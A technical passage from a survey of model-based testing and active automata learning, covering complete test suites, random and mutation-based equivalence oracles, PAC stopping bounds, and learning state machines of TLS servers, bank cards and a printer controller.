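The founders of the field knew about this problem. Moore described thought experiments, not a practical procedure. F. C. Hennie wrote in 1964 that more work was needed before anyone could design such experiments for machines whose number of states might increase appreciably. Chow argued that a tester who has spent enough effort on the specification and the design can reasonably assume a limit on the number of states. As Vaandrager and colleagues note, this assumes that the tester can look inside the system. Engineers testing their own product can do that, but someone learning a model of an unknown card reader has no design to analyse.

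A more modest reply is to treat the result as conditional. If a k-complete suite reveals no difference, either the hypothesis is correct or the system has at least n + k + 1 states. This holds for any system, and it can be useful. For example, a tester who has tried all five-digit sequences on the lock knows that any code must have at least six digits. But the result gives no estimate of how likely a larger system is, and for software with many variables, a few extra states are a small margin.

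### Counting steps instead of states

The proof of the W-method uses the limit on the number of states only to show that the sequences in P, followed by at most k inputs, reach every state of the system. A better reply is that a tester can assume this directly. Vaandrager and colleagues define a fault domain using a set A of input sequences, where A usually contains a shortest sequence to each state of the hypothesis. The domain consists of the machines whose states can all be reached by a sequence in A followed by at most k inputs.

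The idea is that the sequences in A represent common scenarios, such as a normal login, and that a bug creates extra states only a few steps away from them. The definition limits the number of extra states only indirectly, and the limit is much higher than k. With n sequences in A, a machine in the domain can have up to

n + (1 + p + … + pᵏ⁻¹)(pn − n + 1)

states. Vaandrager and colleagues apply this to a learned model of the TCP server in FreeBSD 10.2, an operating system. The model has 55 states and 13 inputs, and for k = 2 the domain includes machines with up to 9,309 states. The usual reading of k = 2 would cover only 57.

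A suite is *k-A-complete* if it is complete for this fault domain and also detects every machine in which two different sequences in A lead to equivalent states. Including those machines makes the new guarantee cover everything the old one did, if A has one sequence for each state of the hypothesis. Vaandrager and colleagues prove that suites produced by the Wp- and HSI-methods already meet this stronger guarantee, and the result extends to the W-method.

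In the example of the forgotten variable, suppose one input sets the variable in any state and has no other effect. The device still has ten extra states, but each is one input away from a known state. A suite with k = 1 is then enough, and the formula gives 910 tests for each suffix instead of 910 billion.

Vaandrager and Melse show that the H-, SPY- and SPYH-methods, which tend to need fewer tests, do not always produce k-A-complete suites. One example is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, inserting a coin and pushing the bar. The SPYH-method produces five tests that detect every faulty turnstile with at most three states. A faulty turnstile with five states passes all five tests, although a single input leads from the locked or unlocked state to each extra state. The input sequence coin, push, coin, push would have revealed the fault. The tests that the SPYH-method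 leaves out are redundant only if the system has at most three states.

The new assumption can also be false. The lock's last state is five inputs away from the start, so a hypothesis in which it never opens needs k = 5 under either definition. A function deliberately hidden behind a long input sequence is therefore still as hard to find as before. The k-A assumption is more plausible for accidental mistakes, such as a forgotten check or an unset variable in an otherwise ordinary session.

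How often real faults satisfy the k-A assumption is an open question. Vaandrager and colleagues report preliminary support for it from models of implementations of four security protocols, including TLS and SSH. Any of these models that were learned can contain only states that some test has reached, so they are weak evidence about states further away. Vaandrager and colleagues also cite experiments in which Felix Hübner and colleagues systematically introduced bugs into a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W- and Wp-methods found clearly more of the bugs than conventional random testing, even when the faulty system lay outside the fault domain. Hübner and colleagues did not measure how many of the faulty systems satisfied the k-A assumption.

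A test suite can find differences that it isn't guaranteed to find, as a variant of the three-a machine shows. This six-state variant, which outputs 0 on the sixth consecutive a, has three more states than the final hypothesis. Its last state is three inputs beyond the familiar states, so both guarantees require k = 3. The suite for k = 0 misses the difference, but the suite for k = 1 finds it because it happens to contain aaaaaa.

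### Using what the hypothesis shows about the inputs

Leaving some inputs out of the middle sequences also reduces the number of tests. Kruger and colleagues use the example of a coffee machine with four inputs: a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. Coffee costs one euro, espresso costs two, and the machine never dispenses tea. The learner's hypothesis has only two states, with none for holding two euros. The sequence coin, coin, coffee, coffee reveals the mistake, because the real machine dispenses a second coffee.

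In the hypothesis, the espresso and tea buttons never change the state. If the tester leaves them out of the middle sequences, the suite for k = 2 shrinks from 112 tests to 12 and still contains the counterexample. The reduction grows with k, because each extra state multiplies the number of tests by two instead of four.

Kruger and colleagues turn this into three rules for selecting inputs. One keeps the *active* inputs, which lead to a different state that the system can leave again. Another suits protocols in which certain inputs, such as those for logging in, matter only at the beginning. The last groups inputs that tend to be relevant together. For example, if a vending machine accepts a 10-cent coin in some state, it probably also accepts a 50-cent coin. For each rule, they prove that the smaller test suite is complete under an additional assumption about the system.

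The rules can fail because they rely on a hypothesis that may be wrong. In the file example from the TTT paper, the command "chmod rw" has no immediately visible effect. In a hypothesis that lacks the writable state, the command changes nothing, so the first rule would discard it even though it leads to the missing state. Kruger and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing all inputs in the last two positions of the middle sequence, but a longer route to a missing state may still need a discarded input earlier.

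They therefore choose among several suites as learning proceeds, treating the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Suites that produced counterexamples earlier are more likely to be chosen later. The full suite can remain among the options, so the smaller ones mainly affect the order of the tests. The method helped only a little with small and medium-sized models, but it made it possible to learn large industrial models that could not be learned before. One model of a component in a chip-making machine has about 100 inputs that always lead to the same dead end, and leaving these out greatly reduces pᵏ.

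*Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* makes a related assumption, that every output after the first error is also an error. This holds in many protocols, for instance because the connection has closed. A tester can then end each test at the first error, and the suite remains complete for all systems that behave this way. The paper's toy version of TLS has four inputs: hello, key exchange, data and close. Stopping at the first error reduces an example suite of seven tests from 18 inputs in total to 11. If the tester also has a reference that correctly predicts all errors, only one test remains, hello followed by key exchange.

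This assumption excludes from the fault domain any server that reports an error and then accepts data anyway, which is an important kind of fault in security testing. The shortened tests stop just before this fault would show, so a tester who wants to find it has to keep the longer tests.

### Machines that follow several paths at once

The W-method was designed for deterministic machines. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends it to machines whose transitions lead to a collection of states instead of a single one. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several next states for the same input, and it accepts a word if at least one path ends in an accepting state. In a *weighted* automaton, the transitions carry numbers, and the output is a number calculated from all the paths.

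The main example in Kocsis and colleagues' paper is the language of words over a and b whose third letter from the end is an a. A nondeterministic automaton needs four states for this language, because it can branch at each a and treat that a as the third letter from the end. A deterministic automaton needs eight, because its state must record the last three letters. The ordinary W-method would require a word that reaches each of the eight states. Kocsis and colleagues need only four words, ε, a, ab and abb, because the sets of states that these words reach can be combined to give all the others. With four suffixes and k = 0, the test suite has 24 words.

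The difference grows quickly. If the a has to be the twentieth letter from the end, the nondeterministic automaton has 21 states and the deterministic one has 1,048,576. The new suite has at most 1,323 words, while the ordinary suite needs at least one sequence for each state of the deterministic automaton.

The two suites offer different guarantees. In the example with the third letter, the 24 words are complete for nondeterministic automata whose states the four chosen words cover in this combined sense. Every deterministic automaton in that fault domain has at most four states. The smaller suite is therefore useful when the tester has reason to believe that a compact nondeterministic automaton describes the system.

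Kocsis and colleagues also assume that each test has one definite result. Their automata can have several paths for the same word, but the system gives the same result whenever the tester repeats it. If the results vary, the tester has to run each test several times. The theory also applies to probabilistic automata, but then it requires the exact probability of each output, which a tester can only estimate from samples. It doesn't yet cover the Wp- and HSI-methods, whose suffixes depend on the state.

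### Testing and learning as inverse processes

In a 1983 passage quoted by Aarts and colleagues, Elaine Weyuker wrote that testing and inference "can be thought of as being inverse processes". A tester starts with a model and looks for experiments that would expose a system different from it, while a learner starts with experiments and looks for a model that explains them. Both need to know which experiments distinguish one machine from all the alternatives.

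The three-a machine shows how close learning and testing are. With k = 0, the W-method gives the runs baa, abaa, aabaa and aaaaa, the same four that L# needed to find out where the last transitions lead. The observation table in L* has the same structure as this test suite, with the sequences for states and transitions in its rows and the suffixes in its columns. So when the table is closed and L* proposes a hypothesis, the learner has already run a 0-complete test suite for it. Further testing can only find something new if the system has more states than the hypothesis, which is why testers start at k = 1.

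*CALF* (van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva, 2017) makes this connection precise by describing learning algorithms and the W-method within one mathematical framework and deriving the correctness of both from the same result. An improvement to a learning algorithm can therefore suggest a matching improvement to a testing method.

The history of learning algorithms also shows that learners face the same limits as testers. E. Mark Gold showed that if a learner keeps adding rows and columns to its table so that every sequence eventually appears, its hypothesis is correct from some point on. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that point, so it needs additional information to know when to stop. Michael Arbib and H. Paul Zeiger described an algorithm that uses an upper limit on the number of states and fills the table with all sequences shorter than that limit. Angluin proved that with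 this limit as the only additional information, the number of membership queries must grow exponentially with the size of the machine.

She then found two ways to avoid exponential growth in the number of queries. Her algorithm ID receives a set of sequences that is certain to reach every state, much as a tester assumes that A and a few more inputs reach every state. L* instead receives answers to equivalence queries. On a real system, a k-complete suite replaces those answers, so the learner again depends on a limit on the number of states, and the exponential growth returns as the factor pᵏ⁺¹.

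## Random and guided testing when complete test suites are too large

Complete test suites soon become too large to run. For the 55-state model of FreeBSD's TCP server, with 13 inputs, the W-method needs about 112,000 tests per suffix for k = 2 and 1.5 million for k = 3. Testers therefore run only a sample of the suite or choose their tests another way.

Random and guided testing give up the guarantee of completeness, but that guarantee matters only for the last hypothesis. All the earlier ones are wrong, and the tester needs just one counterexample for each. The ZULU challenge, a competition in which learners had a fixed number of membership queries and no equivalence queries, encouraged researchers to focus on finding counterexamples quickly instead of trying to prove that two machines were equivalent.

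### Random words and random walks

The simplest equivalence oracle uses random words. For each word, it picks a length, chooses that many inputs at random, resets the system, runs the inputs and compares the outputs with those of the hypothesis. A random-walk oracle keeps sending random inputs and, before each one, resets the system with a small fixed probability. If that probability is 5 per cent, a run has about 20 inputs on average, but some runs are much longer. LearnLib offers both oracles, as Frohme and colleagues show in their overview of the library.

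These oracles take little computation and find mistakes that show up in many situations, such as a wrong output for a common input. They can also find differences that appear only after a long run of inputs in no particular order, such as a device that stops responding after 40 messages of any kind. Systematic tests for a small k may all be too short to find such differences.

Random tests rarely find anything that requires several correct steps in a row. Suppose a server has ten inputs, a login takes four specific messages, and any other message closes the connection. Only one random sequence in 10,000 gets through the login. If reaching a fault takes two more specific inputs, the chance falls to one in a million. The same problem occurs with real protocols. With a million random sequences of up to 50 inputs, only 4 of 50 attempts to learn a simulated version of Ubuntu's TCP server produced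 the correct model.

### Using the hypothesis to get further

The *randomised W-method* picks a state of the hypothesis at random, sends the sequence already known to reach it, adds a random middle part and ends with a random suffix from W. The length of the middle part is also random, so there is no fixed k, but long middle parts are rare. The randomised Wp-method works the same way but takes the suffix from the set for the state that the hypothesis predicts after the middle part.

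In the login example, the learner's hypothesis may have six states: the start, one after each of the four login messages, and the closed connection. The oracle picks the logged-in state in one test out of six. If the middle part has two inputs, they are the right ones one time in a hundred, so the chance of reaching the fault is about one in 600 instead of one in a million.

This only works if the learner has already discovered the login. If the server acknowledges each correct message, the learner can discover the login one message at a time, because each acknowledgement reveals a new state. The lock with the six-digit code doesn't acknowledge individual correct digits. The hypothesis that it never opens has only one state and needs no suffixes to tell states apart, so the randomised W-method does no better than random words.

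Kruger and colleagues point out that a complete suite is useful for sampling even when it is far too large to run in full. If the system belongs to the fault domain and the hypothesis is wrong, the suite must contain a counterexample, so the oracle doesn't have to search all input sequences. Their method of leaving out inputs that seem irrelevant also helps, because removing tests that can't reveal an error makes each random draw more likely to be a counterexample.

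### A printer controller with 3,410 states

In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Wouter Smeenk and colleagues (2015) tried to use LearnLib to learn a model of the Engine Status Manager, a software component in printers and copiers from the Dutch company Océ. The learner built hypotheses easily, but some were wrong, and none of the existing conformance-testing methods the team tried could find a counterexample. If the team had taken the lack of counterexamples to mean that the hypothesis was correct, it would have accepted a wrong model.

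The final model has 77 inputs and 3,410 states. (The L# prototype ran out of memory on this controller, although the benchmark version lists 78 inputs.) At this size, the W-method needs almost 20 million tests per suffix for k = 1 and 1.5 billion for k = 2. These counts are multiplied by the number of suffixes in W, which can be large when W has to separate thousands of states.

Smeenk and colleagues reduced this work by adapting an algorithm that David Lee and Mihalis Yannakakis developed to compute adaptive distinguishing sequences. The algorithm starts with all states as candidates and chooses inputs whose outputs divide them into smaller and smaller groups. On some machines it can't finish, because every useful input would send two candidates to the same state with the same output, after which no test could tell them apart. The original algorithm then reports that no adaptive distinguishing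 sequence exists.

The Océ team kept the unfinished sequence, which still narrows the candidate states to a small group, and used ordinary suffixes to tell those states apart. On average, three tests were enough to verify a state. The team combined these test endings with partly random middle parts and with its knowledge of the software. Learning took around 60 million queries.

The tests alone could not show that the learned model was correct, so Smeenk and colleagues also built a model directly from the controller's software. The developers had designed the component as a statechart, a diagram in which states can contain other states. The team wrote their own translation from this design to an ordinary state machine, which turned out to be equivalent to the learned model. Unlike the tests, this comparison covers every input sequence, but it was possible only because the team had access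 to the source.

The testing method is now available as a tool, Hybrid-ADS, which can generate tests systematically up to a chosen k or keep producing random ones. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) ran it in random mode in their evaluation of bug-finding methods, *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, with an expected ten random inputs in the middle of each test. Hybrid-ADS is most useful when a system has many states that are hard to tell apart. It has no special way of finding an exact sequence such as the lock's code, because the middle of each test is still random.

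### Testing for likely mistakes

Another approach is to work out in advance how the hypothesis might be wrong. For example, a simple car alarm has the inputs open, close, lock and wait, and should arm itself when someone closes and locks the doors and then waits. In a learner's first hypothesis, close and lock both lead from the start state to the same state. The sequence close, lock, wait shows this is wrong, because the real alarm arms itself but the hypothesis predicts no output.

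*Mutation-based test selection* targets mistakes of this kind. A program makes many altered copies of the hypothesis, called *mutants*. In each mutant, two input sequences that reach the same state in the hypothesis reach different states, and only one particular continuation reveals the difference. The program then generates a large pool of random tests, simulates them on the mutants and selects a small number that together expose as many mutants as possible. Only the selected tests run on the real system. When the system passes a test, the tester can rule out every mutant that the test exposes.

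This saves time when simulating tests is much faster than running them. For Ubuntu's TCP server, selecting the mutation-based tests took about 324 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for a simpler method that only tries to cover every transition of the hypothesis. But the mutation-based tests needed less than half as many inputs as the simpler method to find the correct model reliably, and about one fiftieth as many as the Wp-method. VerneMQ, a program that passes messages between devices, takes 0.6 seconds to process each input. At that speed, learning would take an estimated 3.1 hours with mutation-based tests and 63.9 hours with the Wp-method.

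The Wp-method did better on some implementations of TLS. It needed the fewest inputs of any method for OpenSSL 1.0.2, where a very small k was enough. But for GnuTLS 3.3.8 it needed a larger k, and mutation-based testing used about a thousandth as many inputs. A tester doesn't know beforehand which case applies. Unlike ordinary testers, the experimenters knew the correct models, so they could raise each method's budget until all 50 runs succeeded. They had also developed the mutation-based method and knew best how to tune it, which may have exaggerated its lead over other random methods.

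In one experiment, mutation-based testing gave a stronger lower limit on the number of states than the Wp-method, although only the Wp-method has a completeness guarantee. With a budget of 226,119 inputs for the Ubuntu server, learning with the Wp-method stopped at a model with 27 states. Even a finished test suite for k = 2 would only have proved that this model was correct or that the server had more than 29 states. Within the same budget, learning with mutation-based testing reached the true model, which has 57 states. Because a learned model never has more states than the system, this run proved that the server has at least 57.

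Mutation-based testing can also miss errors. In these experiments, the mutants differed from the hypothesis only after continuations of two inputs. Each input added to the continuations multiplies the number of mutants by the size of the alphabet. The calculations are practical for models with up to about fifty states.

### Fuzzers and chains of oracles

*Fuzzing* also uses mutation, but it mutates the inputs instead of the model. A fuzzer makes small changes to existing input sequences and keeps those that cause the program to execute new parts of its code. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues, 2016) compared a fuzzer with learning and conformance testing on programs from the RERS challenge, a software verification competition. On one group of problems, the fuzzer found no counterexamples to the learned models. On another, it found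 more reachable error states than learning and testing did, but missed some that they found.

The fuzzer's advantage comes partly from information that a strict black-box tester doesn't have. Suppose the program in the lock compares the code one digit at a time. A fuzzer can detect that each correct digit makes the program execute new code, even though the lock's output doesn't change. It would need at most 60 attempts to find the code by trying every key at each position, while a tester who sees only the outputs may need a million.

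Different methods find different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them in a chain of oracles, as LearnLib allows. A tester might begin with recorded sessions known to be important, continue with the randomised W-method and finish with a complete suite for a small k. The order affects the amount of testing but not which tests the final hypothesis has to pass. An oracle that never finishes, such as an unlimited random one, needs a test limit or has to come last.

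### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Combinations of Learning and Testing Algorithms for Active Automata Learning*, from Graz University of Technology, compares combinations of four learning algorithms and seven testing algorithms on 39 models. Bernhard Aichernig, Martin Tappler and Felix Wallner later extended the comparison to six learning algorithms and 153 models. According to LearnTwins' project announcement, *Publication in FAC* (2023), the randomised Wp-method performed best overall. Mutation-based testing did well on the smaller models.

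How a learner processes counterexamples also strongly affected its efficiency, and the size of this effect depended on the test method and the type of system. One likely reason is that random tests tend to produce long counterexamples, which take many queries to process in the original L* but far fewer in learners that use Rivest and Schapire's binary search.

The TLS results show that a method that performs best on average may still be a poor choice for a particular system. The randomised Wp-method is a reasonable default for someone who knows little about the system.

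### What knowledge of errors can save

Many inputs to real systems produce only an error. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* tests how much knowing this helps a learner. The experiments use the randomised Wp-method with tests that stop at the first error, and some learners also have a reference that predicts errors. Each run can use up to a million symbols, counting every input and one extra symbol per query.

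The largest savings came from perfect references, which predict every error correctly. With one, the learner found all 115 states in a model of a chip-making machine component, using 8,368 symbols on average. Without a reference, the learner that stopped at errors had found 73 states when the budget ran out, and ordinary L# had found 27. But the experimenters had extracted the perfect reference from the model that the learner was supposed to discover, and they accept that nobody could realistically obtain such a reference for these components or for TLS. A perfect reference is more realistic for the monitors in the benchmark, which engineers derive from a known probabilistic model.

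For TLS, the experimenters wrote references by hand from the public specification, predicting an error only where the specification makes it certain. These references reduced the work needed to learn each TLS model. Two other kinds of reference, which the learner treated only as hints, usually made little difference. ChatGPT-5 wrote one kind from the same specification, and a passive learning algorithm inferred the other from 10,000 random runs.

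A learner that trusts a wrong reference can end up with a wrong model. The table gives the percentage of TLS runs that failed to produce the correct one:

| Reference | Learner trusts predicted errors | Learner also trusts predicted non-errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the correct model | 0 | 0 |
| Written by hand from the specification | 0 | 100 |
| Correct reference with four transitions changed | 55.6 | 100 |
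| Inferred from random runs | 87.1 | 95.1 |

The handwritten references were safe as long as the learner used only their predictions of errors. They did not list every error, so a learner that treated everything else as error-free always failed. It is safer to mix the tests that the reference has shortened with tests that continue until the system returns an error. The reference then affects mainly which tests come first, and a wrong prediction slows the search but doesn't rule out finding a counterexample.

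### A limit on how often the model is wrong

Random testing can provide a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct") if the tester draws the sequences from a fixed distribution. Angluin introduced this guarantee as a substitute for equivalence queries. The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of sequences on which the model is wrong, and δ, the acceptable risk that the procedure accepts a model whose error rate exceeds ε.

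Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences. A random test then passes with a probability below 1 − ε. If the tests are independent, the probability that N of them all pass is less than

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN).

This is at most δ if N is at least (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that means 300 tests.

This calculation covers a single hypothesis, but a learner usually proposes several, and each one is another opportunity to accept a bad model. The solution is to divide the risk δ among them. The first equivalence query may use half of it, the second a quarter, and the i-th a share of δ/2ⁱ. These shares never add up to more than δ, however many queries there are. Putting δ/2ⁱ in place of δ gives the number of tests for the i-th query:

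N(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

With the same ε and δ, the tester needs 369 tests at the first query and 993 at the tenth. Ten queries need at most 6,813 tests in total, and usually fewer, because each query ends as soon as it finds a counterexample. The formula doesn't include the number of states or inputs, so a coffee machine and a printer controller need the same number of tests.

Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use this sample size for inputs with a nested structure, such as matching brackets. They also show why the tests have to be random draws made for this purpose. Their software records every badly nested input that the system accepts during the learner's membership queries. One such input proves that the system accepts more than properly nested sequences. But recording none puts no limit on how common such inputs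 are, because the queries were selected for other reasons rather than drawn from a fixed distribution.

### Rare sequences and large machines

The lock shows that a PAC guarantee can hold even when the hypothesis misses important behaviour. Suppose the tester draws six-digit sequences uniformly at random. The hypothesis that the lock never opens is wrong on one sequence in a million, far below the limit of 1 per cent, so accepting it after 369 tests is consistent with the guarantee. The chance that those tests include the code is less than 0.04 per cent.

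To rule out the wrong hypothesis, the tester would have to lower ε to just below one in a million, which requires about 3.7 million tests at the first query. Trying every code in order takes only a million tests. Random testing takes more because it repeats some codes before it has tried others.

The distribution of test sequences matters as much as ε. If the tests were recordings of the owner using the lock, almost every one would contain the code, and the first would probably reveal the mistake. A random sequence of key presses would almost never reveal it. Anyone relying on a PAC guarantee therefore has to know where the test sequences came from. Even a realistic sample of everyday use provides little assurance against an attacker, who can choose the one sequence on which the model is wrong.

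A k-complete suite avoids this dependence on a distribution. If the lock passes the suite for k = 4, then either it never opens or it has at least six states, whichever keys people tend to press. But passing the suite does not limit how often a hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a server closes every connection after 100 messages, and half of all real sessions reach that limit. A ten-state hypothesis without the limit would pass the complete suite for k = 2, because none of the tests reaches 100 messages, but it would be wrong on half the sessions. A random sample of 369 real sessions would almost certainly expose the mistake.

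### When to stop testing

The first counterexamples usually take few tests to find, because early hypotheses are wrong in many places. As the hypothesis improves, the remaining mistakes become harder to find. A correct hypothesis has no counterexamples, but because its correctness is unknown, testing has to continue until it meets a stopping rule.

This last check can take up much of the total learning time. Pellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which learning a model of an SSH implementation took two days, about half of which went into testing the final hypothesis. When they simulated the system from the learned model, learning took about 40 seconds without the last check.

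Benchmarks usually omit testing of the final hypothesis. The experimenters know the correct model, so they can end a run as soon as the hypothesis matches it. The experiments on error-awareness do this, and so do Pellen and colleagues, because Hybrid-ADS in random mode would otherwise test a correct hypothesis forever. They consider the number of tests a real user would run at this point "always both finite and ultimately arbitrary". Published figures therefore often include the effort of reaching the correct model but not the effort of gaining confidence in it.

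Testers can stop when they finish a complete suite, for which they must choose k, or when they reach the number of tests given by the PAC formula, for which they must choose ε, δ and a distribution. In practice, many people limit the time or the number of inputs. Pellen and colleagues used limits from a thousand to a hundred million inputs for systems that would otherwise have taken more than a week, and kept the results for the largest limit they could complete in reasonable time.

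The PAC calculation also shows how much longer testing helps. At one test per second, a tester can run 86,400 tests in a day. If a single hypothesis passes them all, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong on fewer than about one in 29,000 sequences from the distribution. A second day of testing halves this figure, and halving it again takes two more days. The result applies to the sequences that the oracle generates. The randomised W-method constructs these from the hypothesis, so they may have little in common with ordinary use. A tester who wants to know how often users will see a wrong prediction needs a separate sample of realistic sessions for the last check.

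Stopping doesn't have to be final, because the learner can resume if a monitor finds a counterexample in daily use.

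## Inferring protocol state machines from implementations

Every study of a real protocol needs a mapper to turn the learner's symbols into messages and the replies back into symbols. Some papers call it a test harness or an adapter. Writing the mapper usually takes the most effort, and its design limits what the learned model can contain.

### From symbol to message and back

TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, needs an elaborate mapper. In versions up to 1.2, a client opens the handshake with a ClientHello message listing the encryption methods it supports. The server replies with its choice and usually a certificate. The client then sends ClientKeyExchange, after which both sides can derive the same secret keys. Each side sends ChangeCipherSpec to announce that it will encrypt everything it sends afterwards. It then sends Finished, which contains a keyed hash of all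 the handshake messages so far, so that the other side can check for tampering. Application data, such as a web page, should follow only after both sides have finished these steps.

In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll used a single mapper to learn models of nine TLS implementations. When the learner sends the symbol "Finished", the mapper computes the keyed hash from its record of the handshake, encrypts the message if it has already sent ChangeCipherSpec, and sends the packet. It then collects the server's reply until a time limit expires. If the server has announced encryption, the mapper decrypts whatever follows. It passes only the message types to the learner, such as "ChangeCipherSpec, Finished". Three extra output symbols indicate that no reply arrived in time, decryption failed, or the connection closed.

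The mapper has to store the server's public key, the chosen encryption method, the random values from the handshake, the secret keys for each direction, the record of handshake messages, and whether each side has switched to encryption. The learner sends messages in any order, so it may request Finished before any keys exist. The mapper therefore opens one connection before learning starts to obtain the server's public key and preferred settings. It restores these values at every reset so that it always has values to calculate with, even when a message is out of order.

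The same mapper works for any TLS server. To test a client, the mapper acts as the server, restarts the client for each query and waits for its ClientHello.

### What the mapper hides

Aarts, de Ruiter and Poll, in *Formal models of bank cards for free*, needed a much simpler mapper for cards that follow the EMV (Europay, MasterCard and Visa) payment standard. The mapper has just over 300 lines of code, about 100 specific to EMV, and offers the learner 15 commands. When a command needs a random number or transaction data, the mapper supplies fixed values, because a different random number is unlikely to change which commands the card accepts next. It passes the learner the two-byte status code from each reply and the type of any cryptogram.

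The models don't cover wrong PINs, which the experimenters left out because they would have blocked the cards. The models also lack the normal path on which a bank approves an online payment, because the experimenters didn't have the banks' secret keys.

A mapper can also expose hidden data in a simpler form. The Visa card in the study reports the value of its transaction counter, so the mapper read this value after each query and added "+1" to the output if it had risen. The resulting model shows that the counter rises only when a terminal successfully initialises a transaction.

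A learned model describes the system and the mapper together, and the two may implement the protocol differently. In the model of OpenSSL 1.0.1j, a client that sends two ClientHello messages can never complete the handshake. OpenSSL starts a new record of the handshake at each ClientHello, but de Ruiter and Poll's mapper kept one record for the whole connection. The hashes of the two records therefore didn't match, and OpenSSL rejected the mapper's Finished message. A client that also started a new record at each ClientHello would presumably have completed the handshake.

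### Why a deterministic system can look random

At first, miTLS, a formally verified TLS implementation, seemed nondeterministic. Some of its replies arrived after the time limit, so the mapper reported them as replies to the next message. De Ruiter and Poll solved this by waiting up to 1.5 seconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 seconds for the other implementations.

The problem is worse on servers that the experimenter doesn't control. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) describes learning models of TLS servers over the Internet, where network delays vary and several machines with different software may share one address. A mapper and a server may also interpret an out-of-order message differently, which can make the mapper's translations inconsistent. Whenever a sequence produced a different reply from before, the team ran it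 seven times, kept the most common reply and restarted the learner. If conflicts became frequent, the software increased the time limit.

A majority vote filters out occasional network faults, but it would also filter out server behaviour that occurred in only one run out of seven.

In the laboratory, researchers can change the system instead. Maehren and colleagues report that earlier teams patched implementations of DTLS to make them deterministic. DTLS is a version of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder messages. Researchers working on TCP, the protocol that delivers most Internet data in order, had to exclude retransmissions and other behaviour that depends on timing. The resulting models do not cover faults in the parts that the researchers removed.

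### Letting the learner find the relevant data

A mapper that hides too much data can also make a deterministic system look nondeterministic. Suppose a queue holds at most two values, which must be different. "Push" adds a value and returns OK, or returns an error if the value is already there or the queue is full. "Pop" removes and returns the oldest value, or returns an error if the queue is empty. If the mapper replaces all values with one symbol, the same sequence push, push, pop, pop gives "OK, OK, value, value" when the pushed values differ and "OK, error, value, error" when they match.

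The tool Tomte uses such conflicts to build a mapper automatically. It starts by ignoring all data values. When the learner receives conflicting outputs, Tomte splits a symbol into more specific ones, in this case a push that repeats the first value and a push that uses a new one. It continues until the conflicts disappear.

Another solution is to learn a *register automaton*, a state machine that can also store data values in registers and compare them with later inputs. Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (2026) that handmade abstractions require insight into how a system's behaviour depends on its data. Learning algorithms for register automata find these dependencies by varying the values in their tests. If a system reacts differently to a(1)b(1) and a(1)b(2), it must have stored the value that came with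 a. If it reacts the same way to c(1)b(1) and c(1)b(2), a and c must lead to different states.

The learner now has to try each suffix with several combinations of values. After one stored value, a suffix with one value needs two tests, one repeating the stored value and one using a new value. A suffix with two values needs five tests. After three different stored values, a suffix with two values needs 17 tests. If its first value repeats one of the three, the second has four options, and if the first is new, the second has five, so the total is 3 × 4 + 5. The number of tests grows exponentially with the length of the suffix.

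Fiterău-Broștean and colleagues reduce this number by using what earlier tests showed about the values. Their algorithm usually needs only one combination, instead of all 17, to tell two states apart. It needed significantly fewer tests than two older algorithms on a range of benchmarks, including five DTLS servers.

The algorithm handles only equality tests between values, so it can recognise a repeated session identifier but cannot compute the keyed hash in a Finished message. For protocols that need such hashes, someone still has to write a mapper that does the cryptography.

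### Bank cards that differ from their specification

Aarts and colleagues tested bank cards from three Dutch banks and one German bank, credit cards from Dutch and Swedish banks, and a British Visa debit card. They looked for counterexamples with 1,000 random sequences of 10 to 50 commands, then used the W-method to check for at least one more state. Learning each card's model took between 855 and 1,695 membership queries and less than 20 minutes. The models have four to eight states.

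None of the models revealed a security flaw, but some of the cards don't follow MasterCard's specification. The specification's state diagram has five states, while the models of cards with the Maestro payment application have six or seven. The specification lets a terminal check that a card is genuine any number of times, or not at all. The Dutch Maestro application allows this check at most once before a payment, and the German card requires it exactly once. The German card also approved a transaction without receiving a valid response from the bank. These cards must have passed certification, so Aarts and colleagues infer that certification doesn't check the exact state machine.

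Whether a difference matters depends on what the card is for. The Dutch Maestro application can produce a cryptogram without checking the PIN, which is acceptable because the terminal may check the PIN with the bank. The internet-banking application on the same cards requires a correct PIN first. Omitting that check would be a serious fault there, but the model alone would not show that it was a fault.

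### Nine implementations of TLS

De Ruiter and Poll gave the learner eight symbols for TLS servers, including a heartbeat, a message that keeps an idle connection open. They tested each hypothesis with the W-method for up to two extra states, but didn't extend a sequence once the server had closed the connection. With a larger set of symbols, this shortcut reduced the tests for one version of GnuTLS from 68,578 to 4,126 and the total time from over four hours to 27 minutes.

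The models have between 6 and 16 states. The table shows some of the results:

| Implementation | States | Membership queries | Tests of hypotheses | Time (h:mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.8 | 12 | 1,370 | 5,613 | 0:45 |
| GnuTLS 3.3.12 | 7 | 456 | 1,347 | 0:09 |
| Java 1.8.0_25 | 9 | 584 | 2,458 | 0:41 |
| Java 1.8.0_31 | 9 | 584 | 2,176 | 0:39 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 11 | 680 | 2,348 | 0:16 |
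| OpenSSL 1.0.2 | 7 | 350 | 902 | 0:06 |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | 6 | 392 | 517 | 0:18 |
| RSA BSAFE for C | 9 | 584 | 26,353 | 8:16 |

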